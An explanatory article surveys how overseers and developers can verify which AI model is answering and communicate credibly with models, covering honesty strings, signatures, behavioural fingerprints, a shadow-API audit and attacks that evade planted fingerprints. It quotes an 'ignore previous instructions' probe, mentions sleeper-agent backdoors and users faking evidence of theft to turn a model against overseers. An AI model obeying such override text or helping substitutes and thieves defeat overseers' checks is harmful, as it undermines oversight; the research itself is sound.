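The constitution also covers theft. If someone has stolen Claude's weights, Anthropic no longer regards the people instructing it as legitimate, and Claude's commitment to supporting oversight doesn't extend to them. Claude probably couldn't usually detect the theft, because a competent thief would supply an ordinary system prompt and ordinary requests. Claude could also make the opposite mistake, since a user could give a legitimate copy fake evidence that it had been stolen, hoping to turn it against its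 real overseers.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), relies on a "chain of command". Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models or from users, and each has an authority level that decides which prevails in a conflict (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

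A ranking of sources helps only if the model can tell which source an instruction came from, and models don't always follow their guidance. OpenAI tested several of its models against the Spec and measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour in the Spec, so they don't measure how often a false claim of authority succeeds.

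### A phrase the developer promises never to misuse

Lukas Finnveden proposes a more direct solution in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. He wants developers to be able to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, for example by rewarding a model for evidence that it is misaligned. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because researchers routinely test models in invented situations.

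Finnveden suggests that a developer choose a string of characters, the "honesty string", and promise never to lie to a model in any context where the developer has included it. Researchers could still make things up when the string is absent. The promise would not cover pre-training, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, because that text will inevitably contain people discussing the string and saying false things nearby. The developer would separately promise never to mislead a model about which string is the real one.

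Unlike a passphrase, the string can be public. The developer's software removes it from everything users send, so outsiders who know the string still can't send it to the model. Finnveden recommends announcing it so that later models learn about it from their training data. Outsiders who wanted to prove their honesty to a model could apply to use the string if they let the developer audit their requests for lies.

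Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes how a company might run such a scheme. The promise covers only statements placed between a pair of tags. Designated administrators decide when to use the tags, the security team keeps everyone else from using them, and the company logs each use. A compliance officer reviews the log every quarter and publishes a report.

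Much of the technical work concerns near-copies of the tags. If a user types a tag with an extra space or different capitals, a filter for the exact text will miss it, and the model may not notice the difference. Forethought suggests training models to tell the real tags from similar strings and making the filter catch approximate matches. Alternatively, the company could reserve a single token for each tag. A model receives text as numbered tokens rather than letters, so the software could block the reserved number in anything a user sends. Typing out the tag's letters would produce different tokens.

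Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would also make it easier for users to try to get the tags past the filter and lie to the models.

### Why not use a signature?

Instead of relying on a filtered phrase, the developer could sign messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signatures. But Finnveden says he knows of no scheme that would let a language model check a signature within a single forward pass, the run of calculation that produces one token. The model would need an external tool to do the arithmetic, and it would then have to trust the tool. He guesses that protecting the tool from tampering is about as hard as filtering the phrase. Forethought finds the same problem with a published hash, since a model can't easily compute the hash itself and the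 company could fake the output of a tool that did.

A model that learned to check a signature by doing the arithmetic in its written reasoning would still be vulnerable, because whoever runs it can edit that reasoning and write in that the signature is valid.

Replay is also a problem here. A model might choose a fresh random number, as the bank does, and ask the developer to sign it. But the people running the model control the random draw and can restart the model from any earlier point. They could record one genuine exchange, restart the model, make it choose the same number and play back the old signature. The model would not remember seeing the signature before.

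### Objections to the reserved phrase

One reader of *Being honest with AIs* on the forum LessWrong objected that humanity could never coordinate on such a phrase, because a single defector would be enough to undermine it and millions of people would want to misuse it at once. Finnveden answers that the filter stops most people from sending the phrase to the model. Users could still try to persuade a model that some other phrase is the real one, so he suggests training models to distrust such claims. He concedes that some employees could get round the filter, but thinks it is worth making that harder.

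The filter works only where the developer controls the software. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines chooses every token the model receives, and this includes anyone who downloads an openly published model or steals a private one. Forethought's draft acknowledges that a company may be unable to enforce the rule in some settings and recommends that it train models to understand this. A model that understood the limit would trust the phrase less, even when its developer was using it.

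A developer's good record can even make theft more damaging. Suppose a company has kept its promise for ten years, and its models have learned, correctly, to believe statements that carry the phrase. Anyone who steals one of those models gains a way to make it believe anything.

Another LessWrong reader argued that a developer has too much control over a model for cooperation between them to mean much. The developer selects the training data, can restart training until it gets the motives it wants, and then sets the terms of any deal. The reader proposed that neutral groups committed to building no models act as arbiters. These groups would have less reason to lie than the developer, but the model would still need some way to recognise them.

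Finnveden hopes that models could at least verify that the promise exists. If a company makes it publicly, people will discuss it across the internet, and a capable model might judge that nobody could have faked so much natural conversation. A model could also browse the web to check. A determined attacker could pause the model at each request and invent a suitable page, but Finnveden thinks this might be harder than preparing fake documents in advance. Such evidence could support the claim that the company has this policy, but it can't establish that the company sent the message the model is reading.

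### The record of keeping promises

A reader who knows that a promise is real may still doubt that the company will keep it. One LessWrong commenter compared this to lending a million dollars to an honest friend on good faith alone, and wanted agreements backed by penalties. The commenter acknowledged that breaking a public promise carries some penalty, because it would hurt the company's reputation. Forethought points out that no law prevents anyone from defrauding an AI system.

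The record so far is short and mixed. Finnveden criticises an experiment in the "sleeper agents" research, which studied models with deliberately planted backdoors. The experiment resembled a situation in which a developer would want a model to trust it, but the researchers had nothing to follow through with when the model confessed. He is more positive about an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments, but the original prompt in that experiment made false statements about Anthropic's training.

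To make the record credible, Forethought proposes that the company include logs and internal discussions of the policy in its models' training data, and that it be forbidden to remove examples of violations. Models would then learn about broken promises as well as kept ones. But the company still assembles the training data, so a model also has to trust it to follow this rule.

### What a key outside the model identifies

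The software around a model can hold a cryptographic key securely and use it correctly, but the model itself can't. Both sides of an ordinary API request already use such keys. The customer's software sends an API key, which identifies the customer's account. The provider's server uses its own key to prove that it belongs to the provider's web address, so the customer knows the server isn't an imitation.

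Neither key is tied to any weights. Serpa and colleagues used a single API key to reach every model in their study, changing only the model's name in each request. A provider could likewise replace the weights on a server, and the server would still be able to prove its address.

The provider could also sign every answer together with the prompt and the time. An overseer could later show a regulator what the provider had sent, and the provider couldn't plausibly deny it. But the signing software signs whatever text it receives, whether that text came from the intended model, a cheaper one or a person. To connect a signature with particular weights, overseers would need something like attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the code and weights it is running.

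The same limit applies when a developer wants to be recognised by a model. Software can check the developer's signature on a message and pass the message to the model with a special label. The model can detect the label but can't verify who wrote the message.

### A substitute with all the transcripts

Suppose a group of overseers has worked with one model for two years. They have given it passphrases, tested it with hundreds of challenges and told it things they have told nobody else. The provider has logged everything, and now replaces the model with a different one. It gives the substitute the complete transcripts, either in its context or through a search tool.

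In the morning the overseers ask for the passphrase, and the substitute gives it. They ask what they discussed in March, and the substitute describes the conversation accurately, including a joke one of them made. If they repeat an old challenge, the substitute looks up the original model's answer.

If the provider puts the original model back but withholds the transcripts, the model can't give the passphrase that the overseers had put in its prompt, or any details about March. Its weights haven't changed since the evaluation, but most language models keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless software supplies it. Overseers who relied on shared history would therefore reject the intended model and accept the substitute.

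Someone who had stolen the transcripts could just as easily write to the original model, refer to the conversations in them and pass for one of its overseers.

A secret that the developer had trained into the original but never used would not be in the transcripts, so it could expose the substitute, but only once. The overseers could also ask a question whose answer is not in the transcripts. The substitute would then have to produce its own reply, and the overseers would have to judge whether the original would have written it.

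## Recognising a model by its ordinary outputs

One way to judge whether a particular model wrote an answer is to look for the model's intrinsic fingerprint. This is an identifying trait that nobody planted, such as a habit of phrasing or a numerical pattern, and it results from the model's design and training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, reserve the word "fingerprint" for such traits and call anything deliberately embedded a watermark, but other researchers use the two words loosely. Overseers can use an intrinsic fingerprint on a model that is already in service, without help from its developer. Because nobody designed the trait to be unique, a match can only make it more probable that the model wrote the answer.

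### Asking a model its name

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tried this on 42 models in *LLMmap* (2024) and found that only a few correctly gave their name or origin. Just one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and a model from the company Upstage that it was GPT-3.

A genuine model can give the wrong answer when asked who made it. It can't look up its own file name, so what it says about itself comes from its training or its prompt. Developers often fine-tune on text written by other companies' models, and some of that text includes statements about who made those models. In *Just Ask*'s tests, 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

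Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked four of them the question, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. The answer "Claude" would therefore not help an overseer who suspected that a cheaper Claude model had replaced the one they evaluated.

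A dishonest provider can also tell the substitute model which name to give. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) used a system prompt to make GPT-4 Turbo answer that it was Claude, and made a Llama model answer that it was ChatGPT. A correct name is therefore very weak evidence that the expected model is answering. A wrong name can be more useful if the overseer compares it with records of the name the model gave earlier, rather than with its real name. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4 while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the mistake helps to tell them apart.

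### Writing style

Model families differ in vocabulary and grammar. A style classifier learns these differences from labelled samples and assigns a new text to the family most likely to have written it.

Ordinary questions can be enough to identify a model. Pasquini and colleagues drew three random sets of 30 prompts from a public collection of everyday tasks, such as recommending a film or naming five news websites. They trained their classifier on the answers, and it reached about 90% accuracy across the 42 models once it had enough answers to work from. Such questions are hard for a provider to filter out, but each new set requires collecting new reference answers and retraining the classifier.

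An overseer who holds the intended model's weights can also measure how improbable a given text is under that model. The model's own writing should be less improbable than another model's. Gubri and colleagues found that this worked unevenly. Biomedical questions were the best kind for identifying one Llama model and the worst for identifying Guanaco-7B. Subtle changes to a model are even harder to detect, and Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers are poor at distinguishing a quantised copy from the original.

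### LLMmap's eight questions

LLMmap, a program by Pasquini and colleagues, asks questions chosen because different models answer them differently, while the same model answers them similarly whatever its system prompt or temperature. The researchers selected eight questions from about 50 candidates, each time adding the one that most improved accuracy.

One of the eight queries asks how to build a bomb, because each model has a characteristic way of wording refusals and a system prompt rarely changes the refusal. Three others ask for the size of the training dataset, when the training data ends, and whether climate change is a pressing issue. Another is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. The other three begin with a jumble of brackets and an order to ignore previous instructions, then ask who created the model, which model it is, and whether 9/11 was real.

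LLMmap turns the answers into an identification in four steps:

1. It sends the eight questions and collects the answers.
2. An embedding model, which places texts with similar content close together, converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers. Each question-and-answer pair therefore becomes a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small neural network compresses the eight lists and combines them into a single list of 384 numbers, the signature.
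4. The program compares this signature with stored signatures of known models and reports the closest.

The network in the third step learns from pairs of answer sets. Training moves the signatures of a pair closer together if the same model produced both sets under different system prompts, and further apart if different models produced them. The researchers used 75 combinations of prompt and settings per model, and tested the network on combinations it had not seen.

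This version was right 91% of the time. A simpler version that chooses from a fixed list of 42 models reached 95%, or 90% with only the first three questions. Accuracy fell to 81% when a new model was added without retraining the network, which overseers will often need to do. The fixed-list version did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it mostly confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

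Pasquini and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to identify the model behind an app. A provider trying to pass off a substitute could watch for the eight published questions and forward them to the genuine model.

### Prompts made for one model

An overseer who has the intended model's weights can construct a prompt that gets a chosen answer from that model and almost no other. In TRAP, Gubri and colleagues ask for a random four-digit string and add a suffix that looks like gibberish but makes that model answer with a number they chose in advance, such as 4713.

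The method finds the suffix by calculating which token changes would make the chosen number more probable, trying some of them, keeping the best and repeating this 1,500 times. It also bans digits and 445 related words, because some suffixes revealed the number. One containing "forty seven" and "XIII" led an unrelated model to write 4713 as well.

When the chosen number had four digits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave it 95.2% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. With five digits, the false-positive rate fell to 0.001%, but the model gave the chosen number only 76.8% of the time. The 13-billion-weight version never gave the chosen number in cases where the smaller one did.

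A TRAP prompt is close to an ideal secret challenge because the overseer knows the answer, can commit to it in advance and can make another prompt when the first is used up. But its gibberish suffix is easy to spot, and Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for improbable text could catch it. Some system prompts also stop the suffix from working, so the intended model can fail the challenge.

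*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar technique to trace models that others have fine-tuned from an original. The method puts a string of word fragments before a simple question to make the original model give a particular wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. Across 50 such questions, Llama-2-7b gave the planned answer 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the surrounding text. Eight models fine-tuned from it did so 18% to 58% of the time, and eight unrelated models did so no more than 4% of the time.

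A model can score high without being derived from the original, though. Questions made for version 0.1 of a Mistral model also worked 70% of the time on version 0.2, which was not fine-tuned from version 0.1.

### The ellipse in a model's logits

Log probabilities contain a pattern that is much closer to a cryptographic key. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that this pattern results from the last two operations a model performs before choosing a token.

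By that point the model has condensed the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, its hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, $d$ is 4,096. The first operation, normalisation, rescales the list to a fixed length, which makes it a point on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The second converts this point into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rescaled hidden state, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stretch and shift it, and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. Stretching, shifting and rotating a sphere gives an ellipse, or strictly its many-dimensional equivalent. Every set of logits the model produces therefore lies on the same ellipse, and the weights in the last layers determine that ellipse's shape.

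In a toy model, the hidden state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, normalised so that $a^2+b^2=1$. The vocabulary has three tokens, with logits $2a$, $b$ and $a+b$. If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.8, the logits are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4. Someone who knows the last layer can check that the third logit equals the second plus half the first, and that the square of the second plus the square of half the first equals 1. A forger who made up the logits 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 would pass the first check but fail the second, because the squares add up to 1.17.

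The first check corresponds to an older "linear signature", which outsiders can copy after collecting roughly $d$ outputs. The second check is the ellipse.

To run the check, an overseer needs the weights of the last layer, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. They also need log probabilities from a single step for more tokens than there are numbers in the hidden state. For Llama 3 8B that means over 4,096 tokens, but APIs that return log probabilities typically give only about 20. Researchers have obtained the rest through the logit bias setting, which several providers have since restricted.

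In a test on four open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the model that produced them than to the others. The check even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 model from a copy saved shortly before training ended.

To forge the signature, an outsider first has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. This takes about $d(d+3)/2$ outputs, or 8.4 million for Llama 3 8B. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The time needed to fit the ellipse to these outputs grows with the sixth power of $d$, so doubling $d$ multiplies it by 64. By a rough extrapolation, the fit for a 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years on the 64 processors the researchers used.

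Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and the difficulty is still far below cryptographic standards. A forger could also save genuine outputs and rearrange them to form a different text.

This protects against people who don't have the weights. A provider that has the intended model can run a cheaper one, pick a point on the sphere that favours the cheaper model's next token, and pass it through the genuine last layer. The result lies on the right ellipse. Changing only the earlier layers also leaves the ellipse unchanged. A reseller without the weights would find the check much harder to cheat, though it could still relay requests to the genuine model.

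### An audit of resold models

Cai and colleagues had to simulate dishonest providers, but *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for real ones among "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them, and don't document where their answers come from. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany led the study.

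The team started with papers from two 2024 conferences, found service addresses in the published code, and searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. It identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

Zhang and colleagues then audited three services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each service, 24 endpoints in all, and identified them with a version of LLMmap they extended to 60 models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one, but at a suspiciously large distance.

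| Model sold | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Four of the 11 failures are more convincing than the rest because they matched a small open model from a different developer, which a reseller might use to cut costs. The other seven matched a model from the same developer, and LLMmap is most prone to confuse related models. In one of those seven, the reseller would have lost money by serving GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, since GPT-5 costs five times as much.

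The team tested the method's error rate on six endpoints they set up, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with 3% false alarms and 5% missed detections. At that false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. The trial included the Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner substitutions, which account for four of the seven matches between related models, but not the other three.

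An endpoint can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official API. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, fell from 83.82% on Google's own API to about 37% on the services. On a legal test it fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, the fingerprint correctly matched the model's weights but did not detect the change in its reasoning settings.

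Safety results changed too. Under one method of tricking models into answering harmful requests, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A safety team that tested through a reseller would have thought the official model was safer than it was. An endpoint's price did not predict how far its accuracy fell.

Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence, but not proof, of which model is answering. They don't take it as evidence of what the seller intended, and they don't extend their findings to the 14 services they did not audit.

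### A model missing from the list

The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model with nine billion weights, show why this caution matters. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The team also tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, and it scored 3%.

GLM-4-9B seems unlikely to have answered those mathematics questions. Perhaps the services sent different requests to different models, or used a stronger model that was missing from LLMmap's list. The program reports the closest entry even when nothing is close, and both endpoints were further from GLM-4-9B's entry than any of the eight official models was from its own. The audit may therefore have correctly detected that something other than GPT-5 was answering, but misidentified it.

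Pasquini and colleagues built an extra classifier to recognise when a model is missing from the list. It uses the spread of the distances to all the stored signatures, because the smallest distance varied too much between models for a single cut-off to work. On ten new models it was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Overseers usually want to know whether one particular model is answering, which is easier than identifying an unknown model. They can measure how much the intended model's signature varies and use that to set the cut-off for a match.

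### A copy with its refusals removed

A lightly altered copy of the intended model may be mistaken for the original. Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions fine-tuned by others. The closest to the original was an "abliterated" copy, altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. It answered most of the eight questions much as the original did. The furthest was a version trained on medical data, which had started to say that OpenAI made it.

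Removing a model's refusals is one of the changes overseers would most want to catch, but it changed the signature less than medical training did.

LLMmap isn't reliable at identifying which model another was derived from, either. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 22 suspect models with a list of candidate parents, it ranked the right parent first for only 5 and in the top three for 11. An overseer can't assume that an altered copy will match its parent or that it will look different.

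ProFLingo's scores might be more useful to overseers. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b themselves, the share of planned wrong answers it gave fell from 96% to 62% after only 800 training examples. An overseer who expected 96% would take 62% as a sign of tampering. Jin and colleagues didn't test a copy with its refusals removed, so it is unclear whether such a narrow change would lower the score enough to notice.

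## Secret responses trained into a model

Developers have little control over the traits that make up an intrinsic fingerprint, but they can train a distinctive trait into a model on purpose. A planted fingerprint is a set of secret pairs, each consisting of a question $q$ and a response $r$. The marked model answers $q$ with $r$, and other models almost never do:

$$P_{marked}(r \mid q) \approx 1, \qquad P_{other}(r \mid q) \approx 0$$

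Secret responses trained into a model work like the trained-in passphrase, but with many questions instead of one. Liu and colleagues found the same mechanism under the names "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking".

Most of this research is meant to help owners trace stolen models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. If a thief offers such a model only through an API, the owner can still send it the secret questions and read the replies.

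### Abstract images with random labels

The idea grew out of backdoors in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, chose 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained classifiers on these along with ordinary pictures. These classifiers gave all 100 planned labels. A classifier trained only on ordinary pictures gave 7 of them if it had ten categories, and 1 if it had a hundred. Adding the abstract images to the training changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than half a percentage point.

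The owner publishes commitments to the images and labels in advance, so nobody can invent a set after seeing someone else's model. But a check reveals the images to the other side, which can then retrain the model to label them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets and revealing one at a time, although planting too many lowers the model's accuracy. They also sketch a zero-knowledge proof that would let an owner use one set indefinitely.

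### What makes a good pair

Xu and colleagues list five criteria for a fingerprint:

- **Harmlessness:** the model stays about as good at its ordinary work.
- **Effectiveness:** the owner can reliably get the planned responses.
- **Uniqueness**, which they call reliability: unrelated models don't give those responses.
- **Robustness:** the fingerprint survives fine-tuning, compression and changes to the prompt.
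- **Stealth:** outsiders can't pick out the secret questions or responses.

Satisfying all five is hard. For example, training on gibberish questions barely affects the model's other answers, but a filter can easily spot those questions.

### Ten questions with one answer

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early scheme for models that generate text. The scheme trains a model to answer ten questions with the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each question is a jumble of characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training set also includes 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, which keep the model from producing nonsense. This training takes less than a minute on one chip for a model with 13 billion weights.

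The researchers fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data, as a thief might. When they had planted the fingerprint by updating all the weights, ten of the models gave the secret response to only 32% to 44% of the questions after fine-tuning. Another version of the method trains only the table that converts tokens into numbers, along with a small add-on that the owner keeps private. It scored 100% on every model, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to run the check. The check also combines the suspect model's table with the rest of the original model, so it doesn't test most of the weights that a thief may have changed.

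Rewording the questions as a dialogue made the text-only version much more durable, with a score of 100% in 11 of 12 tests. But *CTCC* (2025), a paper by another team that proposes spreading the trigger over several turns of a conversation, found that the hedgehog pairs scored 0% on two Llama models after further fine-tuning. It suggests that the lighter training method it used to plant the pairs may be partly responsible.

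### Chain and Hash

Anyone can write ten odd questions and claim to have planted the answers. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, make such claims harder to fake by letting a hash choose the responses:

1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. The owner hashes each question together with the full set of questions and the full list of responses.
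3. The last byte of each hash is a number from 0 to 255, which picks that question's response from the list.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives each chosen response with a probability of at least 90%.

The owner proves ownership by revealing the questions and the list, from which anyone can recompute the responses. Changing a single letter in one question reassigns all ten responses, so a false claimant can't just collect the responses that someone else's model already gives and claim them. The chance of ten responses matching by luck is $(1/256)^{10}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-25}$.

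A thief can also disrupt a fingerprint with a system prompt. When Russinovich and colleagues told models fingerprinted with the "hedgehog" response to answer courteously, the probability of that response fell below 4%. They therefore train their own question-and-response pairs under many different system prompts. Gibberish questions then produced the secret response more than 99% of the time under every prompt they tried, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate. Natural questions produced it 82.8% of the time on average.

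### Unlikely but plausible answers

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, wanted to plant thousands of pairs, because an owner has to assume that each pair becomes public once used. Earlier schemes couldn't plant that many without harming the model. A model gives a random answer to a natural question almost no probability, so making that answer likely takes large changes to the weights. Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse on standard tests with more than 256 such pairs planted.

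The Perinucleus method picks an answer that is already plausible according to the model's own probabilities. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability, sets aside the top ones that together make up 80%, and chooses at random from the next three. Suppose a question asks for a breakfast drink, and the model gives coffee 50%, tea 30%, juice 6%, milk 4% and cocoa 2%. The owner would choose juice, milk or cocoa. On average, the chosen answers had a probability of 1.4% before training.

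With this method, the team planted 24,576 challenge-response pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing its performance. When they planted 1,024 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on general instructions, 77% of the pairs survived, compared with 8.9% for random answers planted with the same precautions. With 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived.

Having so many pairs also lets an owner give each customer a differently marked copy and trace a leak to its source. Customers could pool their copies and suppress any answer that differs between them, so the owner plants each pair in a random selection of copies. With about 500 pairs per copy, the researchers could nearly always identify at least one of three customers who had pooled their copies.

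### How often would another model pass?

Suppose a model gives the planned response to any one question with probability $p$, and its answers to different questions are independent. The chance that it passes at least $k$ of $n$ pairs is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Chain and Hash uses ten pairs and requires at least two to succeed. Russinovich and colleagues measured $p$ for unmarked models at under 0.001. At 0.001, the formula gives an unmarked model a $4.48 \times 10^{-5}$ chance of passing, or about one in 22,000. The table compares this with the intended model, for which each pair works 90% of the time, and an altered copy, for which each pair works half the time.

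| Passes required out of 10 | Unrelated model passes | Intended model passes | Altered copy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | Almost always | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 4 trillion | 99.99% | 62% |
| 8 | 1 in $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 93% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{30}$ | 35% | 0.1% |

An owner sets the pass mark at two so that the check still recognizes an altered copy of the model. An overseer would want a higher mark, because the check should reject altered copies. The real figures will be less tidy than these, since a single system prompt can disable all ten pairs at once.

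A pass mark of two also makes false claims easier. On these figures, a claimant who privately tried new sets of questions on a rival's model would find one that passed after about 22,000 attempts. Requiring the claimant to publish a dated commitment before the rival's model exists prevents this.

The other side may also make informed guesses. If it knows the Perinucleus method and has the unmarked original model, it can narrow each answer to three candidates, which raises $p$ to 1/3. It would then answer eight of ten pairs correctly about 0.3% of the time, which is rare but far more likely than for an unrelated model.

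### Ten schemes under attack

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a determined thief could escape these checks. The thief has the weights of a marked model and serves it through a public API. The thief knows how the scheme works but not the owner's random choices, and has no other model of equal quality. To succeed, the thief has to stop the owner's questions from identifying the model while keeping it useful to customers.

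The researchers found four weaknesses. Many checks look for exact wording, so small changes to an answer defeat them. Memorised responses tend to come with unusually high confidence, which a thief who runs the model can see. Some secret questions look nothing like what a person would type. Some fingerprints leave a shared statistical pattern that also shows up in ordinary answers, so a thief can learn it from those answers and remove it.

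| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Weaknesses | Questions evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | One response to several jumbled questions | All four | 100% |
| Chain and Hash | Responses chosen by a hash | Exact wording, high confidence | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Unlikely but plausible responses | Exact wording, high confidence, shared pattern | 100% |
| ImF | Longer responses that hide a code | Exact wording, high confidence | 100% |
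| FPEdit | Short phrases edited directly into the weights | Exact wording | 100% |
| MergePrint | Pairs designed to survive merging with other models | Exact wording, high confidence, unnatural questions | 100% |
| RoFL | Responses to optimised gibberish, with no training | Unnatural questions | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Wrong answers caused by an optimised prefix | Unnatural questions | 100% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about fictitious novels | Exact wording | 94% |
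| Domain-specific watermark | A bias in word choice on one subject | Shared pattern | 65% |

The results include Perinucleus, which Anshul Nasery had helped design. The attacks usually reduced the model's performance on four standard tests by less than 10%. The models had about one to eight billion weights, and the researchers did not study reasoning models or models that use tools.

The 100% evasion figures partly reflect strict checks. When the owner accepted the secret response anywhere in the answer, evasion fell to 95% for Chain and Hash and about 90% for FPEdit. A thief might still be caught at 95%, because the Chain and Hash test used 128 pairs and about six would still have worked. If an unrelated model had a 0.1% chance of matching each pair, it would match six or more in only about one test in 200 million. Looser matching makes chance matches more common, though, and at 1% per pair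 this would happen in about one test in 500.

### A key held outside the model

In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to fix several of these problems, especially the risk that a thief could learn a pair in one lawsuit and pass it to another thief, who could train it out of the model before the next lawsuit. Their main secret is a key of 32 hexadecimal characters. The key sets up an encoder, a separate program that scrambles text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version.

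In a dispute, a judge scrambles a text not used in an earlier case and sends it to the suspect model. The reply only has to be close to the original, and an error-correcting code repairs some deliberate changes. In tests on 12 models, iSeal still worked every time after attacks that deleted words, paraphrased replies or trained the model to forget a disclosed pair. Prompts made with a slightly wrong key never worked.

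The scrambled prompts aren't natural language, so the kind of filter that defeated RoFL and ProFLingo might catch them too. The security argument covers only an attacker who has seen a limited number of pairs, and most of the experiments used a simple two-layer linear encoder. The key is outside the model, but the ability to unscramble the prompts is in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets that ability.

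### Teaching the pairs to a substitute

The attacks on the ten schemes all make a stolen model fail its owner's check, so the 100% figures are of little use in judging the threat from a substituting provider, which needs the wrong model to pass. Such a provider can take used challenge-response pairs from its own logs. It can then return the stored response whenever a challenge is repeated, or fine-tune the cheaper model on the pairs. This fine-tuning would repeat what the owner did to plant the pairs, which is meant to be easy. The hedgehog scheme needs only 60 training examples.

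How much a used pair reveals about the unused ones depends on the scheme. The hedgehog questions all have the same answer, so a provider that has seen one pair can guess the answers to the other nine questions. With Chain and Hash, a private check reveals only the questions that the overseer sends, but a public proof of ownership reveals all ten pairs. Perinucleus pairs are more independent of each other, although the attack study found that word frequencies could reveal some responses. An overseer with 24,576 Perinucleus pairs could use ten a day for more than six years.

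Even an unused pair fails as a check if the provider recognises the question and relays it to the genuine model. Jumbled questions are easier to spot than natural ones, so they are as much of a problem for overseers as for owners. Natural questions, however, were less reliable under unusual system prompts.

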